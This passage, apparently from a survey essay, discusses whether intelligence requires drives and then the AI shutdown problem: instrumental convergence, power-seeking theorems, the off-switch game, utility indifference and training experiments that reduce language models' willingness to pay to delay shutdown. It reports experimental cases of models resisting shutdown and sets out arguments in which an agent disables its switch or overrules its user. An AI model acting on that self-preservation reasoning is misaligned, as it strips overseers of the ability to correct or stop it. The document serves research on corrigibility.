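Jeff Hawkins goes further than Sutton and holds that a system can be intelligent without any motivation. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he locates human intelligence in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he thinks learns a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which has no goals of its own. He attributes motives to older parts of the brain. In his example, those parts signal hunger, and the neocortex recalls two places that had food in the past, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The older parts then reject the field because of the tigers. Hawkins concludes that machines will have motives only if their designers deliberately add them.

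Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shares much of Hawkins's picture of the brain, agreed in 2021 that goals are separate from intelligence. But he doubted that a system could think well about hard problems if it learned only by prediction. Such a system keeps the hypotheses that come true and drops the others. This method fails for hypotheses about the system's own next step, because "I will move my arm" or "I will draw a diagram of this problem" comes true if the system acts on it, whether or not it is a good plan.

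Byrnes therefore thought that a system needs reward to select useful thoughts. With reward, it can learn when to break a problem into parts and when to give up on an approach. He accepted that a system might produce easy answers without reward, as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seemed to. He also accepted that somebody might find a way to solve harder problems without it.

Much as his argument would suggest, developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its method in January 2025. It gave a pretrained model problems with known answers and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without prescribing the steps. The model learned to write longer solutions, check them and go back over its mistakes. Its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to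 over 70%. The method depends on having a way to check answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation on the newest successor to Chollet's puzzles, argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields that their pretraining covered well and where correctness can be measured exactly.

Prediction alone still achieved more than Byrnes's argument suggests. In 2022 researchers found that language models reason better when prompted to write out their steps, even without further training. The models had presumably learned to do this from worked solutions in their training text. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as versions trained with reward, although the reward-trained versions did better with a single attempt. Other researchers have found that longer training with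 reward does produce new solutions. If Yue and colleagues are right, reward mostly makes good lines of thought more frequent, which is close to its role in Byrnes's argument.

But this reward depends only on whether an answer matches one that people supply. Reasoning models are therefore good evidence that reward helps a system learn to think, but they provide no evidence that the system needs drives like hunger. Byrnes's view of reward and Hawkins's view of drives could both be right.

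### From competence to a world model

Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether language models have a world model, partly because people use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several uses, including models that predict how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the term a precise meaning, an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, and prove a theorem about world models in this sense. A transition probability is the probability P that taking a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state.

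The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state. It receives a goal as an input, and always chooses the same action when the goal and the history are the same.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot may have to repair a machine step by step, or else find an engineer and report the fault.
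- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

If these hold, anyone who can give the agent different goals and observe its choices can work out each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time (P = 0.5), the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.1 if the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0) at goals with up to 51 sub-goals. With 201 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.05. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, P can still be estimated from its behaviour to within 0.1, provided it achieves that rate on goals with 501 sub-goals. An agent therefore needs an accurate world model for long tasks even if it usually fails at them.

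In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, a robot might have to press a worn lift button ten times, when the button works 70% of the time. The robot can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. If r is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. If r is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore switches goals when r goes from 6 to 7. An observer who sees this can conclude that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more presses would narrow the range.

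Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the fourth assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model in their sense. It can always choose the best action if it knows which one is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know the probability.

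The first theorem implies that an agent competent at achieving goals has a world model, but not that anything with a world model pursues goals. A notebook could contain all the transition probabilities without pursuing anything. The theorem is therefore compatible with Hawkins's map, and also with supplied goals, since in the proof somebody gives the agent its goals. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

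The theorem also bears on Sutton's side of the argument, because a language-model agent that met its assumptions would have to contain a world model even though its training began with human text. Real workplaces don't meet the assumptions, because much of what matters there is hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

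Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help to explain animal minds. An animal that could die at its first mistake has to succeed without practice, and doing so across many tasks would require a world model. If so, danger played a role in the history of intelligence. But the theorem assumes only that a system can succeed in this way, and people can train a system to do that without putting it in danger.

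### How fully models use their abilities

A defender of the practical claim, that a system without drives won't become or stay competent, can reply that an agent may be able to do something and still not make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something close to this. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

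(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choice would give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its abilities would allow over random choice. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully, so the measure separates effort from skill. To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests.

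They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five simulated blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks with an unreliable instrument and stack the two tallest | All the models seemed to fall short of full goal-directedness, the best two only slightly |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible | Several models used their abilities fully |
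| Plan and execute | Build two such towers, with a 20% chance that an action went wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o built well when tested on that alone but did not carry this over |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | Again all seemed to fall short, the best two only slightly |

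The most common failure was taking too few measurements. A single reading of a 10 cm block was typically wrong by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings would halve that error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

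Everitt and colleagues tested whether the longer text of larger tasks was confusing the models. They led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of using its full abilities.

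This gives some support to the practical claim. These models had a goal and the ability to reach it, and still did less than they could. They ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when they had to rebuild a tower that kept falling down, so the shortfall looks like a fairly stable trait. However, all eight models are now old, and the tasks were small. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measurement. In that case the models were balancing several supplied goals. The study also had no human comparison, and people with drives skip measurements too when they are busy with something else.

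Other researchers have looked for the goal inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved across a grid towards a goal square. The researchers could recover a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions broadly fitted this map. As the model reasoned, its internal activity represented these positions less and the next move more. The agent therefore seems to have represented its target internally, even though the target came from outside.

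### Working out an unstated aim

Unlike the model in Everitt's tasks, which knew what it had to build, a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move and, in some games, click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, and ran up to a million random moves to check that luck would not get a player through any level after the first.

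The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the number people need. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public took part in the human tests. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect the standard.

| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| People | Can solve 100% of the games |
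| Best AI systems at launch, March 2026 | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons of models from different companies. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the scores came from different harnesses. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

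An older model also did far better with more memory. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when its earlier reasoning was kept and its history was condensed. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the game's first level. A model that seems unable to pursue a goal may therefore be failing largely because it cannot remember what has already happened.

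The paper describes goal-setting as choosing what to aim for on the basis of "intrinsic drive" and clues in the environment. The tests require less than this, because the designers decided what counts as winning and the player only has to discover it. In its account of Astra's results, ARC Prize describes goal-setting as identifying target states when rewards are rare, and does not mention drive. ARC Prize gave even the human players an incentive, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed.

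Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented for the games. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. This seems to conflict with Sutton's claim that such systems make no changes when something unexpected happens. He could still say that Astra revised only its notes and code, not its connections.

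ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. Models may also have trained on similar material. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests this happened with the earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering even though its prompt hadn't mentioned it. Still, a defender of the practical claim could have cited these games in March 2026 as something that people do easily and systems without drives can hardly do at all, but could no longer do so by September.

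### Curiosity when reward is rare

Drives have a more obvious use when a system learns from scratch by trial and error. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player must climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a rolling skull before scoring any points. A learner that starts with random moves almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. A learning system that Google DeepMind tested on dozens of Atari games in 2015 scored zero on this one.

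Engineers can add a curiosity reward, a bonus that the system earns for reaching something unfamiliar. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues used two networks to calculate it. One, whose random connections never changed, turned each screen into a list of numbers. The other learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions were poor for new kinds of screen and improved as the screens became familiar, so its error measured novelty. The system's reward was the points from the game plus a bonus that grew with this error. With this bonus, the system scored better than the average human player and occasionally finished the first level.

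Sutton also thinks a learner's reward should include something for understanding its environment better, which he calls a sort of intrinsic motivation. A curiosity reward leads a machine to experiences it can learn from, which is roughly what Hayes thought drives do for a child. The practical claim is partly right, because a machine that rarely gets outside reward may learn only if it also has a constant incentive to explore the unfamiliar.

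A badly designed exploration bonus can stop a learner from exploring. If the bonus rewards any failure to predict, the learner may stop in front of a television that shows random pictures, because it can never predict the next one. Burda and colleagues reduced this problem by having their network predict the result of a fixed calculation on the current screen, rather than what would appear next. The designer chooses the bonus and can remove it later. A language model may not need a bonus for every unfamiliar game, since it has already learned from text how people explore.

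These results mainly weaken the practical claim that intelligence needs goals. A system needs something to direct its learning, and often something to make it explore, but people can provide both. The results are weaker evidence on whether a system without drives stays competent in a job that changes over months, because the tests cover short tasks. They don't affect the historical claim, and they can't refute a constitutive claim that includes having a stake in the definition of intelligence. But anyone who holds that constitutive claim has to accept that a system can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game, and reach it efficiently, without being intelligent.

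### An AI system that only explains

People who supply a system's goals could also try to leave most of them out. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI". Its first part, a world model, would produce theories to explain what people have observed. Its second part would use those theories to answer questions and state how certain the answers are. If asked about a new drug, the system might give a 70% probability that the drug lowers blood pressure, but it would not try to get the drug approved. Richens and colleagues group the proposal with others for passive oracles, which are essentially world models that answer questions.

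Researchers also call a system that answers questions and has no aims in the world "tool AI". Byrnes was once enthusiastic about the idea, but came to doubt that such a system could be very capable, because it would lack the reward that selects useful thoughts. The success of reasoning models suggests that developers could partly solve this problem by rewarding the system for correct answers. They would have to choose the questions carefully, because a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that bring themselves about. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Scoring the system on questions about the past would avoid this, because its answers couldn't change what had already happened.

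Such a system would also be easy to turn into an agent. Richens and colleagues note that people can use an accurate world model to find good ways of pursuing any well-defined objective. A programmer could write a harness that lists the possible actions, uses the world model to predict which is most likely to achieve some result, carries it out and repeats. The goal would then be in the harness, and the world model would be unchanged. Whether the whole system has a goal therefore depends on what people build around the model.

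Byrnes's other objection is that many people would want to build AI agents. He argued that people want robots and a life without drudgery, and he didn't think the world could agree to do without agents unless there were very solid proof that they would cause a catastrophe. Demand since then supports him. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes the commercial success of Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write software. His objection shows that a system without aims would not replace agents, but not that it would be less intelligent. Bengio and his colleagues allow for this by proposing that Scientist AI also serve as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

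## Why a goal can give a system reason to resist correction, and how design can remove it

An agent can have reason to resist shutdown even if it has no survival instinct, because it usually can't reach its goal once it is off. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can also have reason to resist being reprogrammed to fetch tea, because it would then be less likely to fetch coffee. If this reasoning is right, a system can be hard to correct even when people supplied all of its goals.

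### Survival as a means

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves whatever their goals were. He called this and similar tendencies "basic drives". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge like hunger. He pointed out that almost everyone has good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. Omohundro's tendencies are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals.

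Bostrom's argument begins by separating intelligence from final goals, the goals that an agent seeks for their own sake. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that certain intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For self-preservation, the argument has three steps:

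1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent is still running then, it can often do something to make success more likely.
3. So it has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival.

An agent will work toward its present goal next year if it still has that goal then, so it also has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing it. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its intermediate goals whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones. Bostrom thinks software may have more reason to protect its goals than to protect itself, because a copy with the same goals could continue the work.

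Pace's *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public online argument that Zador and LeCun's article separating intelligence from the survival instinct led to. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a tiny imaginary world where a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee and a person nearby might switch it off. The robot also has a button that disables the person. Suppose delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, ambition or fear.

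Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it is, but it depends on a reward that counts only coffee. If the reward also subtracted even 0.02 for disabling the person, the robot would do better to accept the 1% risk. LeCun made much the same point when he replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He added that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would keep a way to add terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly.

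A natural end to the task does help in the coffee example, but not in another participant's example of a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Adding terms to the objective later is itself a correction. A machine that pursues only its present objective has reason to prevent that too, because the new terms would make it work less toward that objective.

### Do intelligent systems reason like this?

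In 2026 Quanta Magazine asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct. He answered with the instrumental argument, which is that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". By this argument, the agent will derive the goal of surviving even if nobody gives it that goal.

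The magazine then put this argument to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who replied that it is old and rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. Someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She cited the writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the single-minded agent in these stories resembles a large corporation pursuing profit.

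Mitchell is right about the coffee, but her example shows only that the instrumental reason is weak in that case. People want many things besides coffee, including the goodwill of their colleagues, and a cup of coffee isn't worth a fight. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, whereas accounts of convergence usually assume one overriding goal. People do resist interruption when the task matters more. A surgeon halfway through an operation may refuse to leave the room, for the patient's sake rather than her own. So intelligent agents can have the reason Hinton identifies, but he goes too far in assuming that any of them would act on it.

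In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, because the others may include respect for what people want. Nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how much each one counts. Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction need the stronger premise that agents would resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

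Boudry has also criticised the argument in an essay for Human Progress. He thinks it projects onto machines the kind of goals that evolution gave animals, which apply in every situation and never lapse. Designers can instead give machines goals that hold only while the system is running and always give way to further instructions. He points out that no chess engine resists when somebody unplugs it just before checkmate.

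The chess engine is a less reassuring example than it looks, because its world model contains a board and pieces but no plug, and none of its moves could protect the plug. An agent that manages a company's computers may know that its operators can stop it, and may have access to the program that does so. Boudry also suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it resists, but if shutdown also left it with zero, it would lose nothing by trying. The penalty has to make resistance worse than shutdown, and the system has to have learned to care about the penalty. Some leading language models have resisted shutdown in artificial experimental scenarios, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduce or remove the resistance.

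### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put the argument in mathematical terms that don't depend on comparing machines with animals or people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they asked how many of the possible reward functions would make it best for an agent to keep its options open. A reward function assigns a reward to each state of the world, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

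A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can let someone switch it off, or it can stay on and settle permanently in one of three places, A, B or C. Suppose these four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, "off" has the highest reward in 6, and staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters. If the agent could reach 99 places instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of the orders.

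The proof depends on swapping rewards. In any order where "off" is best, exchanging its reward with A's gives an equally possible order in which staying on is best. The same exchange works with B and C, so each order that favours shutdown corresponds to three that favour staying on. The general theorem, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out, requires the larger set of possible futures to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that the rewards can be swapped. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), stresses that the tendency comes from this kind of symmetry in the environment and not from imagining machines as human.

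The theorem is a count of possible goals, but designers don't choose a goal at random. If they deliberately reward a system for stopping when asked, the number of other rewards they could have chosen hardly matters. The theorem also applies to optimal policies, which real training may not produce. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't generally aim at reward.

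In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theorem with training. In Thorstad's account, they assume that training rules out every reward function that would have led to worse behaviour in the situations the agent met, and leaves the rest equally likely. In a new situation, a reward function that favours shutdown is then no more likely than the same function with two rewards swapped, which would lead a patient agent to stay on. The more states there are to swap with, the less likely shutdown becomes.

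Thorstad objects that this treats training as if it taught nothing about new situations. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away, but the length of this list doesn't make an honest person more likely to steal it. A trained model has likewise learned something general about theft, and one that would leave a garden snake alone will probably leave an albino snake alone. I think this defeats the assumption that every option is equally likely. It doesn't show that a model will comply with a shutdown request in unfamiliar circumstances, since models sometimes generalise badly. Estimating that risk takes experiments, because counting the possible actions can't measure it.

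The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A large sum of money and a large scientific library, for example, open up different possibilities. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cites the related argument that agents with different goals may well adopt different intermediate strategies.

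Shutdown is easier to rank than money and libraries, because an agent that is off can do almost nothing. But an agent that stays on after its operators tell it to stop has disobeyed them. If it cares about obeying them, staying on has a drawback even though it leaves more possibilities open. Designers can therefore try to remove the reason for resistance by shaping what the agent values.

### A machine that has reason to ask

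A system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off without interfering. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a fuller definition in 2015. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Much of the research concentrates on the instruction to shut down because, according to *Human Control* (2023), a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

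*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. When considering an action, it has three choices: act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

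Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows which it is and never makes a mistake, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to the person is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does better by deferring.

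People do make mistakes. Let e be the chance that the person decides wrongly, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Deferring stops being an advantage when the person's error rate reaches 40%, which is also the chance that the robot is wrong about the action. The two match because, when the possible gain and loss are the same size and the action looks good on balance, the robot does better by deferring only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

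A robot that is certain the action is good therefore gains nothing by deferring, because acting and deferring to a faultless person are both worth 10. If the person makes any mistakes, deferring is worth less than 10, and the robot has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

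The result also depends on the robot treating the switch as a source of information. If the person pressed it at random, deferring would be worth only 2 times the chance of being left on, so the robot would do better to act. Resistance isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

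Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to do. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's reason to wait, but beyond a certain point it made the robot less valuable to the person. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for systems that do complicated work.

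### When the machine trusts itself more

Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the game does not guarantee deference because its assumptions are too strong. One of his objections is to the case for deferring, which resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information can never make an agent expect to do worse. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Correct revision also takes so much computation that real systems can at best approximate it, and a sensible system would not count on revising correctly.

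Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that always welcomes information. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with equal probability, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she really prefers. But she might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants, and the advantage of asking disappears if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

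Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if he could ignore it, but deferring requires him to obey it. If she misleads him 2% of the time, his best choice is to book the hotel whatever she says.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice when she is more likely to be wrong than he is, if his initial beliefs about her are sensible. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down exactly what people want, and Neth expects the right initial beliefs about what people want to be just as hard to specify. A machine with strange beliefs would be confident for bad reasons and ignore the people trying to stop it. He gives the example of a machine so sure of its plan against climate change that it turns the sky permanently orange without asking.

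Whether a machine should defer to a person depends heavily on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure that an action is worth +10. If the action would otherwise be worth −10, the machine should defer only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand times. If it would otherwise be worth −1,000, the machine should defer to someone who errs up to about 9% of the time. Thorstad similarly argues that an emphatic request to stop is evidence of danger, which should make a machine take rare disasters more seriously. These considerations favor deferring only if the machine considers the disaster possible and counts it as bad.

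A machine may also know things that its operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can lead it to avoid shutdown even if the operator is rational and both want the same result, and that obvious remedies can make this worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several models of imperfectly rational people, that a machine without any uncertainty will disable its off switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary to this design, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer.

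### Making shutdown cost nothing

Another design, known as utility indifference, tries to make the agent indifferent to shutdown without requiring it to trust the person's judgement. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function. The term changes with circumstances so that the agent always expects as much utility from shutdown as from continuing to run. Soares and colleagues studied the idea in 2015.

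For example, a delivery robot has an expected reward of 8 if it finishes its round and 0 if somebody switches it off. Its designers add a reward of 8 for shutdown. If the chance of shutdown is q, the robot's expected reward is now 8q + 8(1 − q), which is 8 whatever q is. Protecting itself would lower its reward by 1, to 7, so it doesn't. Later in the day, when the expected reward from the remaining deliveries is only 3, the reward for shutdown also falls to 3.

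The weakness is that the two sides balance exactly, so any small advantage can decide what the robot does. If the cable to its off switch lies across the shortest route, and cutting it saves work worth 0.1, the robot gets 8.1 by doing so. If the switch breaks and repairing it takes work worth 0.1, the robot leaves it broken, which fails Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible system repair safety measures. The robot may even press the switch itself if that saves effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

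An indifferent robot also learns nothing from the switch. It responds the same way whether an operator stops it just before an accident or leans on the button by mistake. Its advantage over the robot in the off-switch game is that it doesn't resist careless operators, but its goals also give it no reason to help careful ones.

Rewarding shutdown more than continued operation would produce the opposite fault. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design in which every state except shutdown brings a negative reward, so the agent switches itself off as soon as it can. This agent is fairly safe but does no work. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that this difficulty is general. Under conditions that seem harmless, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if shut down will try to cause shutdown, and one that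 prefers the outcome it expects if left running will try to prevent it, even if it has to give something up to do so.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's proposal drops these theorems' assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley would instead train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers a long run with five coins to a long run with four, and a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but it has no preference between any long run and any short one.

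Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between a long run with four coins and a short run with two, adding a fifth coin to the long run would make it prefer that run. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, because the runs differ in length. His design therefore gives the agent no reason to cut the cable, at least when the only advantage of cutting it is a longer run.

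Thornley argues that such an agent, if it also meets some other conditions, will never pay to change its chances of an early or late shutdown. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the agent will collect 2 coins if shutdown is early and 6 if it is late, for an expected total of 4. It could spend one coin to raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. An ordinary agent would pay, because its expected total would rise to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 coins. Thornley's agent considers each shutdown time separately. Paying would leave it with 1 coin instead of 2 if shutdown is early and 5 instead of 6 if it is late, so it doesn't pay.

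Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a way to train this behaviour and tried it on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. The agent plays the same grid many times. It can press a button that delays shutdown, which usually lets it reach more valuable coins. Its reward depends on the share it collects of the coins available in a run of the length it chose, so a longer run doesn't bring a higher reward just because it offers more coins. The reward also shrinks each time the agent chooses a length it has already chosen often. To do well, the agent has to vary the length at random and collect as much as it can each time.

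Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026). On grids they had not seen in training, the networks scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means splitting evenly between two. The share of available coins they collected was also larger than that of networks with ordinary training, by 11% with one training method and 18% with another. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that acting partly at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

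The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. They then faced a new kind of question, in which they could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely, as in the example with the coins.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
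| Chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The lower chance of paying is the more important result, because the training contained no questions of that kind. After training, both models also picked the best option for each length almost every time. But a 30% or 23% chance of paying is much too high for a safeguard, and these are small models answering short questions. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

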